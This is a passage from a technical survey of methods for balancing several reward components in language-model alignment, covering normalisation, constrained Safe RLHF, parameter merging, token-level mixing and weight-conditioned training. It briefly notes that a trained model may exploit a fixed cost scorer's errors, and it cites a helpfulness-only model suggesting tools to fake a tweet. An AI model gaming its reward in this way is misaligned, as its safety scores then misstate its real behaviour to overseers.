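Liu and colleagues' main argument is that GRPO loses information. With two replies and two yes-or-no rewards, it gives the same advantages, −0.71 and 0.71, whether the better reply earns one reward or both. Normalising each reward separately doubles the advantages when the better reply earns both. Liu and colleagues also claim that this helps when three replies score (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other, but the normalised scores are exact opposites, so with equal weights they still cancel to zero.

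In five runs on a 1.5-billion-parameter model learning to use software tools, separate normalisation raised average accuracy from 30.2 to 32.8 percent and correct formatting from 76.3 to 80.7 percent. On difficult mathematics problems with a length limit, another 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 29.4 percent accuracy, compared with 23.1 percent under GRPO. The model had scored 29.8 percent before training, so separate normalisation avoided most of the loss seen under GRPO but did not improve accuracy. All these rewards are based on facts such as format, length and correctness. Scorers for humour or helpfulness are noisier and could benefit less.

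*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes four failed runs with variants of this method. It says the normalisation weakened the signal for correct answers, but one run crashed or became unstable and another ran out of memory, so the logs are weak evidence against the method.

A more general problem is that std(rₖ) changes from prompt to prompt. If every reply to a question about tax is almost equally dry, tiny differences in the humour score can count as much after normalisation as the difference between a good joke and none on another prompt. *RAGEN-2* (2026) gives a lower bound on the noise in GRPO's training signal that is inversely proportional to the reward's variance, and the same reasoning applies to each component here. Normalising the sum instead doesn't avoid the problem, because components that pull in opposite directions can bring the standard deviation of their sum close to zero (*Question-Specific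 Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning*, 2026).

Changing the divisor for each prompt also changes the user's trade-off. *BalCapRL* (2026) treats it as a benefit that two replies with the same weighted total can receive different advantages, since this preserves information about each component. But a user whose preferences match the weights has no reason to favour either reply.

For personalisation, dividing by a fixed s is therefore the better starting point. The developer can then subtract the group's mean without dividing by its standard deviation. Liu and colleagues tried GRPO without that division, and the model never learned the required format. But their correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and their format reward from 0 to 1, so the difference in scale may have caused the failure.

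### Replies that no weights select

Even with perfectly scaled scores, a weighted sum can never select some reasonable replies. Suppose a helpful reply scores (1, 0) on helpfulness and humour, a funny reply scores (0, 1) and a balanced reply scores (0.45, 0.45). No reply beats another on both scores. But for any non-negative weights that sum to 1, the balanced reply has a weighted total of 0.45, while the better of the other two has at least 0.5.

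A trained model can still return the balanced reply because of the penalty, but it does so less often the harder the developer trains for the weighted total. If the reference model gives all three replies equal probability and the weights are equal, the balanced reply appears 32 percent of the time with β = 1 and 0.3 percent of the time with β = 0.01.

One response is that the compromise isn't needed. A model that returns the helpful reply half the time and the funny one the other half has average scores of (0.5, 0.5), which are better than the compromise's on both components. More generally, if a model can choose at random between any two ways of replying, its possible average scores form a convex set, meaning one with no dents, so every point on the Pareto front is the best, or tied for the best, under some weights. Lee and colleagues also make this argument, but call it an idealisation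 for a single network.

A good average may not satisfy a user who sees one reply at a time. This user wanted replies that are both helpful and funny, but each one is either helpful or funny, never both. They might not mind this over many casual conversations, but they probably would when asking a medical question. Averaging is also a problem for safety across users, because a very safe reply to one person does not make up for a dangerous reply to another.

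Changing the weights in equal steps doesn't change the results in equal steps, a problem that Lee and colleagues trace to work by Das and Dennis in 1997. If the balanced reply improves to (0.55, 0.55), it wins only when the helpfulness weight is between 0.45 and 0.55. Of eleven evenly spaced weights from 0.0 to 1.0, five select the funny reply, one the balanced reply and five the helpful reply. A user moving a slider from one end to the other would see two sudden changes near the middle and no change elsewhere. The developer can reduce this unevenness by measuring the results and adding settings where the results change fastest.

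Training can also miss improvements that a weighted sum would reward. In *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) train directly on comparisons, with a separate loss for each component. They note that a weighted average of the updates can make one of two components worse even when a different update would improve both. Their method adjusts each update to help the component that would otherwise improve least, and limits each component's share of the adjustment to the user's weight for that component. According to their convergence theorem, the method still converges to a critical point of the same weighted loss, so it doesn't remove the limits of the weighted sum.

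### Raising the worst component

To favour balanced replies, the developer can score each reply by its lowest component and maximise that score. In the example, the purely helpful and purely funny replies each score 0, while the balanced one scores 0.45. The developer has to take the minimum for each reply before averaging across replies. If the developer instead maximises the lower of the two average scores, choosing at random between the helpful and the funny reply scores 0.5, which again beats the balanced reply's 0.45.

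This max-min rule amounts to preparing for the least favourable user, because the weights that give a reply its lowest total put everything on its worst component. Lee and colleagues describe RMOD, a method by Son and colleagues that finds these worst-case weights at every step while a fixed model writes. Users don't need to state a preference, but they have little control over the result.

The minimum rule depends on how the components are scaled, because the arbitrary constant in the humour scores can decide whether humour is ever the lowest component. Subtracting a reference score for each prompt removes that constant. The rule also ignores every score except the lowest, so in the three-reply example B and C tie at 0.5, although C is much funnier and B much safer.

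The Chebyshev rule is a weighted version. The developer sets a target for each component, multiplies each shortfall by the user's weight, and picks the reply whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. With targets of 1, the rule picks the original balanced reply when the helpfulness weight is between about 0.36 and 0.64, and one of the extreme replies outside that range. The log-sigmoid transformation favours balance more mildly. With reference scores of 0.5, the unweighted sum of the transformed scores also puts the balanced reply slightly ahead.

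### A floor on one component

A developer may not want harmlessness to fall below a certain level, however well a reply scores on other components. They can set a floor and maximise the weighted total among replies that meet it. But a floor can also remove all personalisation. In the three-reply example, a harmlessness floor of 1.0 leaves only B for every user. Setting a floor also requires a score with a meaningful zero, which ordinary comparisons do not provide.

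*Safe RLHF* (2023) introduced a widely used way to train with such a limit. It replaces the harmlessness reward with a cost that is higher for more harmful replies. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) explains how the cost gets its zero: annotators also label replies as safe or unsafe, and training treats each label as a comparison with an imaginary reply at the boundary. A reply counts as safe if its cost is zero or less. The goal is to maximise the average reward E[R] while keeping the average cost E[C] at or below a limit d. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) writes this as a single objective,

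E[R − λ(C − d)],

in which λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is the price of each unit of cost. Training works as follows.

1. Annotators compare replies for helpfulness and, separately, for harmlessness.
2. The developer trains a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harmlessness judgements.
3. The language model writes replies to a batch of prompts, and both models score them.
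4. If the average cost is above the limit, λ rises. If it is below, λ falls.
5. PPO updates the language model using the new λ, and the process returns to step 3.

*Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the approach to models that take images, gives the update for λ as

ln λ_new = ln λ + α · λ · J,

where α is a learning rate and J is the average cost when the limit is zero. Using the logarithm keeps λ positive. With λ = 1, α = 0.1 and an average cost of 0.5, λ rises to 1.05. The method also divides the combined signal by 1 + λ, so reward and cost each get half the weight at λ = 1, and cost gets 80 percent at λ = 4. Safe RLHF is therefore still a weighted sum, but training finds the weight that meets the limit.

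*BeaverTails* (2023) reports that this training lowered the costs of replies from Alpaca-7B, an early open model. The costs came from a fixed cost model, so the language model may have learned to exploit a scorer's errors.

A model can also meet a limit on average cost and still give unsafe replies. If half its replies have a cost of −3 and half have a cost of 1, the average is −1, which meets a limit of zero even though half the replies are unsafe. The same thing can happen between users. If one model serves everyone with a single λ, replies to cautious users can bring down the average while people who put most of their weight on humour get replies above the limit. The developer should check the cost separately for different weights, and may need a different λ for each.

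Later methods tighten or simplify the constraint. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the trained model meets its limit, and requires it to do so with high probability. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* replaces the changing λ with a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two other successors: RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs rather than the average, and SafeDPO, which replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning. The paper's own method, LARA, leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off while the model writes. RAD most directly addresses unsafe replies that an average would hide, while LARA would suit a developer who expects to change the limit often.

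A simpler option is to reward one component only when another reaches a threshold. Liu and colleagues tested this on a seven-billion-parameter model that had to solve mathematics problems within a length limit. Brevity was much easier to learn than correctness. Reducing the weight on brevity from 1.0 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on the AIME problems by at most 1.3 percentage points. When they rewarded brevity only in correct answers, accuracy on these problems rose from 53.1 to 57.7 percent, but the share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2 to 12.3 percent. Adjusting the weight on brevity then had a more predictable effect.

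The same approach could reward humour only in replies that are safe enough. Liu and colleagues' formula gives a reward of zero below the threshold, which works when zero is the lowest possible reward. But humour scores can be negative, so an unsafe reply could get a higher reward than a safe reply with a poor joke. To prevent this, the developer has to either shift the humour scores above zero or give unsafe replies a lower reward than any safe reply can get.

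## Combining models trained on single components

Instead of training one model for each set of weights, a developer can train one expert for each component, which is a copy of the language model trained to maximise that component's score. Three components take three training runs, however many users there are. Given a user's weights, the system either averages the experts' parameters into one model or runs the experts side by side and mixes their probabilities for each next token. Running the averaged model takes less compute, but mixing probabilities follows more directly from the penalised objective and helps explain why averaging works.

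### Averaging parameters

Rewarded soups, the method of Rame and colleagues, has three steps.

1. The developer trains M experts from one shared starting model, giving them parameters θ₁, ..., θ_M.
2. The developer chooses mixing coefficients λ₁, ..., λ_M, which are non-negative and sum to 1, and computes θ = λ₁θ₁ + ... + λ_Mθ_M.
3. The merged model, with parameters θ, writes the replies at the same cost as a single expert.

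The simplest choice is to set λ equal to the user's weights. The developer can also try several values on a set of validation prompts and keep the one with the highest weighted reward. This requires generating and scoring replies, but no further training.

A network's output is not a linear function of its parameters, so a point halfway between two good models could be a bad one. Rame and colleagues therefore rely on two working hypotheses. The connectivity hypothesis is that, on every component k, the merged model scores at least as well as the same average of the experts' scores:

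R_k(λ₁θ₁ + ... + λ_Mθ_M) ≥ λ₁R_k(θ₁) + ... + λ_M R_k(θ_M).

If the helpfulness expert scores 2.0 for helpfulness and the humour expert scores 1.0, an equal mixture should score at least 1.5. The Pareto hypothesis is the stronger claim that the merged models together cover the Pareto front, so that for any reward weights, some λ gives the best model the training procedure can reach.

Both hypotheses depend on the shared starting point. Two networks trained from scratch can do the same job with their internal units in a different order, and averaging their weights would then combine unrelated units. Experts that start from the same pre-trained model keep their units in the same roles if their weights do not change much. Rame and colleagues note that connectivity fails for networks trained from scratch, and that attempts to reorder the units first have had only moderate success.

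Each expert is a low-rank adapter, which leaves the original network unchanged and adds a product of two narrow matrices, BA, to its large matrices. A developer who merges adapters should average these products, because averaging B and A separately creates terms such as B₁A₂, which combine one expert's B with another's A and which no training run produced.

The main language experiments date from 2023 and used LLaMA-7B, an early open model, to summarise text. Two scorers rewarded the summaries, one for completeness and the other for factual accuracy. Rame and colleagues compared the merged models with models trained separately for each weighting. They measured hypervolume, defined here as the area between the front and an ideal point, so lower is better. The merged models scored 0.367 on Reuters news and the separately trained ones 0.340. On Reddit posts the figures were 1.176 and 1.186.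 Merging two experts was thus about 8 percent worse on the news and 1 percent better on the Reddit posts, and it took a fraction of the training.

However, these were easy cases. Lee's team found that scores for summary quality and faithfulness are nearly unrelated, so there was little conflict between them. In the tests on assistant replies, all the scorers measured whether an answer was adequate and differed only in how their developers had built them.

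*Evolutionary Soups* (2026) includes a harder case with three components: helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4 on two of them, a model trained for those weights reached a weighted reward of 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.68 for merged experts. But the separately trained models came from single runs. On another task, with all the weight on one component, such a model scored 0.65 and the merging method's expert scored 0.96, although both should have maximised the same component. The gap of 0.15 in the first case could therefore come from a poor training run.

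Equal steps in λ may also produce unequal steps in behaviour. *Swiss-Knife* (2026) reports that merged models clump together along the front, with a spacing score of 0.0865 against 0.0024 for its own method (lower is more even). This measure is biased towards the paper's method, whose scores moved by less than 0.05 on each component across all the weights tested, so the gaps between its points were bound to be small and similar in size.

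### Merging opposed preferences

Jang and colleagues tested averaging on preferences that conflict. They started from Tulu-7B, a version of LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions, and trained one expert model for each of six preferences. The preferences covered the two levels of expertise, concise or exhaustive answers, and a friendly, funny style or an unfriendly one. GPT-4 provided the preference labels for replies to 10,000 prompts. For each simulated user, they merged the three experts that matched the user's choices.

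The evaluation used 50 open-ended prompts and all eight combinations of preferences. A judge compared two systems' replies on each of the user's three preferences, giving 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. The system with the higher total won the comparison. The table gives each system's average win rate against the others, leaving out ties.

| System | Judged by GPT-4 | Judged by people |
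|---|---|---|
| Merged experts | 55.2% | 55.3% |
| One model trained with rewards on all eight combinations | 52.5% | 58.7% |
| One model trained to imitate replies that GPT-4 picked | 53.0% | 52.2% |
| Original model with the preferences in its prompt | 51.7% | 44.7% |
| Model trained on general preferences | 43.6% | 46.7% |
| Original model without the preferences | 44.0% | 42.4% |

Merging clearly improved on writing the preferences into the prompt, at least for the 24 crowdworkers, who favoured the merged experts in 62.5 percent of direct comparisons. It is less certain whether merging beats training a single model on all the combinations. GPT-4, which had also labelled the training data, preferred the merged experts 53.0 percent of the time, while people preferred them only 43.8 percent of the time. With at most 400 comparisons, the standard error for GPT-4's figure is at least 2.5 points,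 so the merged experts' small lead there could be chance. Jang and colleagues also used the 50 evaluation prompts to decide which version of each model to keep, so the absolute win rates over untrained models may be too high.

When GPT-4 judged only which reply was better in general, the model trained on general preferences did best, while the merged experts did about as well as the original model. Some of the merged experts' shortfall is unavoidable, because a judge that isn't told the user's preferences will mark down a curt, unfriendly answer even if the user asked for one.

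To test how easily the system could grow, Jang and colleagues added two more styles, sassy and sarcastic, which raised the number of combinations to 16. Merging needed two new experts, while the single model was retrained on all 16 combinations. The merged experts still won 59.1 percent of comparisons with it, as judged by GPT-4. Jang and colleagues say the training required grows linearly for merging and exponentially for the single model. That is fair if the single model has to see every combination, but it is still one model, and it might learn to handle combinations it has never seen.

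### Training experts on skewed mixtures

Averaging can miss the best trade-off even when each expert is perfect. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, show this with a toy model that has only two parameters, x and y, and two rewards:

r₁ = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)²

r₂ = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)².

The experts are at (1, 1) and (3, −1). With equal weights, averaging gives (2, 0), where the weighted reward is −3.5. The best point is (2, −0.6), where it is −2.6. Averaging misses this point because it ignores how sensitive each reward is to y. Moving y a given distance from a reward's ideal value lowers r₂ four times as much as r₁, so the best y is closer to the second expert's.

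The example also shows that one of the two hypotheses behind rewarded soups can hold while the other fails. The merged model, at (2, 0), has rewards of −2 and −5. These are well above the averages of the experts' own scores, −4 and −10, so the connectivity hypothesis holds. But the point (1.6, −0.26) scores higher on both rewards, at −1.96 and −4.13, so the merged model is not on the Pareto front.

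Xie, Zhang and colleagues train each expert on a mixture that favours one component without ignoring the others. For two components the training rewards are

h₁ = b·r₁ + (1 − b)·r₂ and h₂ = (1 − b)·r₁ + b·r₂,

with b between 0.5 and 1. In the toy model, b = 0.6 puts the experts at about (1.8, −0.45) and (2.2, −0.71). Their average is (2, −0.58), and its weighted reward is within 0.001 of the best. The experts are now closer to the compromise, so averaging has less room to go wrong.

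The mixing coefficients can no longer equal the user's weights, because each expert already contains some of every component. For two components the right coefficient is

λ₁ = (w₁ + b − 1) / (2b − 1), with λ₂ = 1 − λ₁.

For M components, the developer builds a matrix with b on the diagonal and (1 − b)/(M − 1) everywhere else, then multiplies its inverse by w. *Merge and Guide* (2025) compares the error of this scheme with that of plain averaging, which it treats as the special case b = 1.

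On a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, skewed mixtures gave a hypervolume of 1.24 for helpfulness and harmlessness, compared with 1.06 for plain averaging. Hypervolume is the area that the front covers, so higher is better. For helpfulness and humour, the figures were 1.24 and 1.12. Part of the gain may come from an extra step, in which Xie, Zhang and colleagues moved the merged parameters 10 to 50 percent further from the starting model. They evaluated the results only with reward models and GPT-4.

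The method depends heavily on b. Xie, Zhang and colleagues chose among 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 by running 20 percent of the training for each. Lee and colleagues later found that the front collapses at some values on helpful-assistant prompts, especially at 0.6, which they identify as the original work's recommended value. The formula for λ may explain this. For a user who puts all the weight on the first component, b = 0.6 gives coefficients of 3 and −2, while b = 0.8 gives 1.33 and −0.33. At 0.6 the merged model lies far outside the line segment between the experts, where the connectivity hypothesis does not apply, and the larger coefficients amplify any error in the difference between the experts. A developer who uses this method should therefore test the extreme weights first.

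### Mixing next-token probabilities

The exact solution of the penalised objective shows how to combine experts without touching their parameters. If expert i reaches that solution for component i, then exp(r_i / β) = Z_i · π_i / π_ref, where Z_i is the number that makes the expert's probabilities sum to one. The optimum for the weighted reward is

π_w ∝ π_ref · exp((w₁r₁ + ... + w_M r_M) / β),

where ∝ means equal up to a factor that makes the probabilities sum to one. Replacing each exp(r_i / β) by the expression above, and dropping the Z_i because they do not depend on the reply, gives

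π_w ∝ π_ref · (π₁ / π_ref)^w₁ · ... · (π_M / π_ref)^w_M.

When the weights sum to 1, the reference model cancels:

π_w ∝ π₁^w₁ · π₂^w₂ · ... · π_M^w_M.

The ideal model for any user is therefore the product of the experts' distributions, each raised to that user's weight. The reward models are no longer needed once the experts are trained. The derivation assumes that every expert had the same reference model and the same β. If expert i had its own penalty β_i, its exponent becomes w_iβ_i / β, and the reference model gets the exponent that brings the total to 1. A developer can use this to strengthen or relax the penalty after training.

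Suppose the next token is either "Sure" or "Sorry". The helpfulness expert gives "Sure" a probability of 0.9 and the harmlessness expert gives it 0.2. With equal weights, "Sure" gets √(0.9 × 0.2) = 0.424 and "Sorry" gets √(0.1 × 0.8) = 0.283. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.6 for "Sure" and 0.4 for "Sorry". With weights of 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness, the probability of "Sure" rises to 0.81.

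In a product, an expert that gives a token a near-zero probability keeps that token rare unless the expert's weight is small. This is useful for harmlessness, but it makes the mixture sensitive to differences between tiny probabilities. Lowering a token's probability from one in a million to one in a billion makes no visible difference to an expert's own replies, and training barely distinguishes the two. But in an equal mixture of two experts, the same change reduces the token's share by a factor of about 32.

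The formula also explains why averaging parameters can work. A token's logit is the logarithm of its probability plus a constant, so multiplying the experts' distributions, each raised to its weight, is the same as averaging their logits. If the experts have stayed close to their starting point, their logits change almost linearly with their parameters, so averaging the parameters roughly averages the logits. Rame and colleagues prove a version of this for experts that remain close together. A developer can check whether merging is suitable, without further training, by comparing the merged model with the mixture of probabilities from the same experts. If the mixture is much better, the experts have moved too far apart to merge.

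### Whole replies and single tokens

The product formula is exact for whole replies, but no system can list every possible reply, so in practice systems apply the formula one token at a time. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2024) proposes this method and calls it multi-objective decoding (MOD). At each step, every expert computes next-token probabilities from the text so far. The system raises each expert's probabilities to the power of the user's weight for that expert, multiplies them together, and picks a token from the result.

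This is an approximation because the best next token depends on what can follow it. Suppose each reply has two tokens, and both experts open with "Sure" or "Maybe" equally often. After "Sure", the helpfulness expert continues with "go" 90 percent of the time and "stop" 10 percent, and the harmlessness expert does the reverse. After "Maybe", both always continue with "wait".

With equal weights, the combined scores for whole replies are √(0.45 × 0.05) = 0.15 for "Sure go", 0.15 for "Sure stop" and 0.5 for "Maybe wait". The ideal model therefore opens with "Sure" in 0.3 / 0.8 = 37.5 percent of replies. Mixing token by token gives 50 percent, because both experts give "Sure" that probability and the method ignores what follows. The exact probability of a token includes an extra factor, found by combining the experts' probabilities for each continuation in the same way and summing the results.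 This factor equals 1 when the experts give the same probabilities to what comes next, and it shrinks as those probabilities diverge. Without it, the system too often starts replies that the experts would finish differently.

The MOD paper acknowledges that decoding a whole-reply distribution token by token may reduce quality, and that most of its analysis ignores errors in the experts. The outcome can also be far from balanced. In the comparison reported in *Swiss-Knife*, MOD had the highest safety score of any method, 0.992, but its quality score was 0.348, against 0.800 for Swiss-Knife.

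One way to reduce the error is to let the mixing coefficients differ from the user's weights. Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Souping*, use each token's Q-value, which is the reward for choosing the token plus the value of the best penalised continuation. Multiplying each expert's Q-value by the user's weight and adding the results does not generally give the Q-value for the weighted reward, for the reason given in the example. Chow and colleagues assume that every reward is a linear function of the features that the reference model computes from the text, and that only a limited stretch of recent text matters. They show that every optimal Q-value is then also linear in those features. The Q-values for a new user may therefore be a different combination of the experts' Q-values, with coefficients λ that differ from w and can be negative. Their method learns λ for each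 user and combines either the experts' outputs or their adapters.

Chow and colleagues prove that the resulting model matches the optimal one if the experts can reproduce the user's Q-values exactly. A handful of experts can rarely do this, since a large model's features have thousands of dimensions. The bound on the lost reward also stays above zero even when the match is perfect, which Chow and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. The theory also makes the strong assumption that rewards use the reference model's features, whereas developers usually let a reward model learn its own. The theory explains why mixing can work and when to expect errors, but it doesn't guarantee a good result with three or four experts.

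### Small reward models that guide a frozen model

Running several full experts takes a lot of compute, and training them may be impossible for a very large model. *GenARM* (Xu, Sehwag and colleagues, 2024) leaves the language model unchanged. For each component, it trains a smaller reward model that can score individual tokens. An ordinary reward model scores finished replies, so its scores for partial replies are unreliable, and finishing a reply for every candidate token takes too long. In the paper's timings with seven-billion-parameter models, a method that completed part of the reply for each candidate took 131 seconds to write 128 tokens, while GenARM took 7 seconds.

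GenARM builds the reward for a reply from the probabilities of a small language model, π_r:

r(x, y) = log π_r(y₁ | x) + log π_r(y₂ | x, y₁) + ...

The developer trains it on ordinary comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry loss. This form does not restrict what the reward can express. Any reward becomes a log-probability after subtracting log Σ exp(r(x, z)), summed over all replies z, and that amount is the same for every reply to a prompt. While writing, the system picks the next token from

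π_base · π_r1^(w₁/β) · ... · π_rM^(w_M/β),

rescaled to sum to one. Here π_base is the frozen language model and each π_ri is the reward model for component i. The calculation still goes token by token, so it leaves out the same look-ahead factor as MOD.

Xu and colleagues tested helpfulness and harmlessness on Alpaca-7B with 500 prompts, using GPT-4 as the judge. The guided model achieved better trade-offs between the two than merged experts and did about as well as separate models trained for each weighting. When asked to post a tweet that looks as if it came from the president, a model trained only for helpfulness suggested tools for faking one, and a model trained only for harmlessness refused outright. The guided model with equal coefficients advised against impersonation and suggested a parody account. Reward models with seven billion parameters could also guide a model with 65 billion,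 which Xu and colleagues lacked the resources to train.

The scales of the components still matter. Xu and colleagues let the exponent go up to 5 for harmlessness but only up to 1 for helpfulness. A developer who puts a user's weights straight into the formula could get a very different balance from the one the user intended.

With three components, GenARM runs three reward models for every token. *PARM* (2025) replaces them with a single reward model that adapts to the weights by blending separate sets of adapter parameters, one for each component. *UniARM* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) also uses a single reward model, but it computes one set of features for all components, then uses the weights to rescale and shift those features.

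Xie, Ban and colleagues compared the three methods on helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. They trained the reward models on a seven-billion-parameter Tulu 2 and used them to guide the 13-billion-parameter version with 36 sets of reward weights. In the table, a higher hypervolume means a better Pareto front. To get the mean weighted reward, they multiplied the scores by the requested weights and averaged the result over all 36 sets.

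| Guide | Hypervolume | Mean weighted reward | Seconds per 128 tokens | Trained parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenARM | 97.4 | 1.07 | 18.6 | 18.9 million |
| PARM | 119.2 | 1.21 | 8.7 | 6.3 million |
| UniARM | 125.6 | 1.34 | 8.7 | 6.3 million |

A single guide scored better than GenARM's separate reward models and was more than twice as fast. One likely reason it scored better is that it is trained with mixed weights, whereas GenARM's models are first combined when the system writes a reply. The public reward models that labelled the training pairs also scored the results, so some of the gains might not appear with other scorers. In a separate test on helpfulness and harmlessness with Alpaca-7B, UniARM's hypervolume was 129, compared with 89 for MOD and 69 for merged experts.

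### Memory, speed and new components

The methods differ most in the resources they need after training. In the table, M is the number of components, and each expert or reward model is assumed to be a separate network.

| Method | Networks running for each token | What they must share | To add a component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged experts | One merged model | Architecture and starting model | Train one expert |
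| Averaged experts trained on skewed mixtures | One merged model | Architecture and starting model | Retrain every expert |
| Mixed probabilities (MOD) | M full experts | Vocabulary and reference model | Train one expert |
| Separate guides (GenARM) | The frozen model and M smaller ones | Vocabulary | Train one reward model |
| One guide (PARM, UniARM) | The frozen model and one smaller one | Vocabulary | Retrain the reward model |

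The models must share a vocabulary, meaning that they split text into the same tokens, because multiplying their probabilities only makes sense when those probabilities refer to the same piece of text. They don't need to share an architecture, so mixing can combine experts of different sizes. MOD's product formula holds only if the models also share a reference model, though the software will run even if they don't.

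An expert with seven billion parameters at two bytes each takes about 14 gigabytes of memory, so three full experts need about 42. If the experts are adapters on one network, the total falls to little more than 14 gigabytes, but the system still has to run that network three times for each token.

Averaging can be awkward when many people use the service at once, although it appears to need the least computation. Each set of reward weights needs its own merged model, and a server is most efficient when many requests use the same parameters. With adapters, the server can keep one network for everyone and merge only the small matrices. Mixing probabilities avoids the problem because everyone uses the same experts and only the exponents differ.

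Averaged adapters are a sensible starting point when there are few components and the developer can train the model. They take little compute to run, and if the merged models perform poorly, the developer can switch to mixing the same experts' probabilities. A guide makes more sense when the language model is too large to train. If the list of components will keep changing, separate guides may be worth their slower speed, because adding humour, for example, doesn't require the developer to retest how well the harmlessness guide was trained.

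### A small portfolio

Merging and mixing offer a model for every possible set of weights, but nobody can inspect that many models for safety or quality. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026), in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, look for a small portfolio that contains a nearly optimal model for every user. If J_w(π) is the weighted reward of model π minus its penalty, and opt(w) is the highest value that any model can reach, some model in the portfolio must satisfy

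J_w(π) ≥ (1 − ε) · opt(w) − δ

for every w on the weight simplex. The developer chooses the tolerances ε and δ. The search works as follows.

1. Lay a grid over the simplex that is finer where small changes in a weight are large relative to the weight itself, but stops becoming finer close to zero.
2. Find the best model for one grid point and record its score on each component.
3. Use those scores to work out which other grid points the model already serves well enough.
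4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a point that no model serves yet, until none is left.
5. Remove models whose grid points the others can cover.

Step 3 saves most of the work. For a fixed model, J_w is linear in w, so opt(w), the maximum of J_w over all models, is convex. Its value halfway between two weightings is therefore at most the average of its values at those weightings. For example, if the best possible value is 2.0 with all the weight on one component and 1.6 with all the weight on the other, it is at most 1.8 with equal weights. If a model already in the portfolio reaches 1.7 with equal weights, the developer knows it is at most 0.1 below the best without training a model for that weighting.

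Kim and colleagues used MOD for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, starting with 61 grid points, computing models for 14 and keeping 6. The search saved much less when they trained models for a mathematics task with two rewards, where it needed between 6 and 13 runs on a grid of 13 points to end with three models. Their portfolios generally had smaller worst-case gaps than the same number of evenly spaced or random weights, with a few exceptions for very small portfolios. However, the search had tried more settings than it kept.

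The theoretical limit on portfolio size is far looser than these results. It is

M · (2 + (6/μ) · log(1/α))^(M − 1),

where μ and α set the tolerances. With three components and both at 0.1, the limit is about 59,000 models. The guarantee is also relative to what the training or mixing method can achieve, so a portfolio built from poor experts will be close to a poor optimum.

Kim and colleagues give an example of how evenly spaced weights can add a near-duplicate to a set of replies. For a question about whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun, MOD gave almost the same reply with equal weights as with all the weight on one component. Weights of 0.70 and 0.30 produced a clearly different answer, and their search selected those instead of equal weights. A developer could show users a set of replies chosen this way as presets, so they wouldn't have to choose numbers.

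## Training one model that takes the weights as input

Merging and mixing build each compromise from experts that never trained on it. A weight-conditioned model trains on the compromises themselves. It receives the user's weights along with the prompt, so one network can serve every user. If J_w(π) is the average weighted reward that model π earns when it receives the weights w, the usual objective is to maximise

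E[J_w(π)], with w drawn from a distribution p over the weight simplex,

minus the penalty for straying from the reference model.

The model learns to use the weights because they change which replies get a high reward. A long, factual answer gets a high reward when helpfulness has a weight of 0.9 and a low one when humour has that weight. Developers can put either target scores or the weights themselves in the prompt, or let the weights change the model's parameters.

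### Target scores in the prompt

Rewards-in-Context, by Yang and colleagues, needs no reinforcement learning because the model learns from existing replies, each labelled with the scores it received. SteerLM, an earlier method published by Dong and colleagues in 2023, also trained a model on replies labelled with several attributes. According to Yang and colleagues, SteerLM used a small set of whole-number values, such as 0 to 10, and did not aim for the best trade-offs between attributes.

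The offline stage of Rewards-in-Context has three steps.

1. The developer scores every reply in a dataset with each reward model and rescales each component to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
2. The developer adds these scores to the end of the prompt, rounded to one decimal place, each after a marker for its component.
3. The language model learns to predict the reply from the prompt and the scores.

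Poor replies are useful here because they show the model what low-scoring replies look like. After training, the system inserts the desired scores. A humour score of 3 should then produce a reply like those that scored 3 for humour in the dataset.

Few replies in the dataset score very highly on several components at once, so the model has few such examples to imitate. The online stage produces more of them.

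1. The developer picks 20,000 prompts and asks for the maximum score on every component except one, which gets a random target.
2. The model writes replies, and the reward models score them.
3. The developer discards replies that fall below the 70th percentile on every component.
4. The model trains on the remaining replies, labelled with the scores they actually received, and on some of the original data.

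Because the last step relabels the replies, a reply that misses its target scores is still a correct training example for the scores it received. Yang and colleagues found that most of the improvement came from the new replies and that discarding the weak ones added only a little.

Users supply weights, so the system has to convert them into target scores. The obvious conversion is linear, from the lowest score at a weight of 0 to the highest at a weight of 1. Yang and colleagues instead ask for the highest score on any component whose weight is at least 1/M, where M is the number of components. Below that, the target is

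M · wᵢ · (r_max − r_min) + r_min.

They set the range of the rescaled scores to about −4 to 4. For two components, the targets are as follows.

| Weights | Linear targets | Targets in Rewards-in-Context |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.0, 0.0) | (4.0, 4.0) |
| (0.7, 0.3) | (1.6, −1.6) | (4.0, 0.8) |
| (1.0, 0.0) | (4.0, −4.0) | (4.0, −4.0) |

With equal weights, the linear conversion sets the target at an average reply on both components, which users don't want. It also did worse in the experiments. To replace it, Yang and colleagues derived a family of conversions by maximising the weighted sum of the targets under a limit on their overall size. But for the version they use, the exact solution sets every target to its maximum whatever the weights, so they modified it by hand.

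The last row of the table shows a remaining problem. A weight of 0 means that the user does not care about a component, but the conversion sets its target to the lowest possible score. If a user wants only humour, the targets therefore include the lowest possible helpfulness score. A developer could stop targets from falling below the dataset average, although this would need testing.

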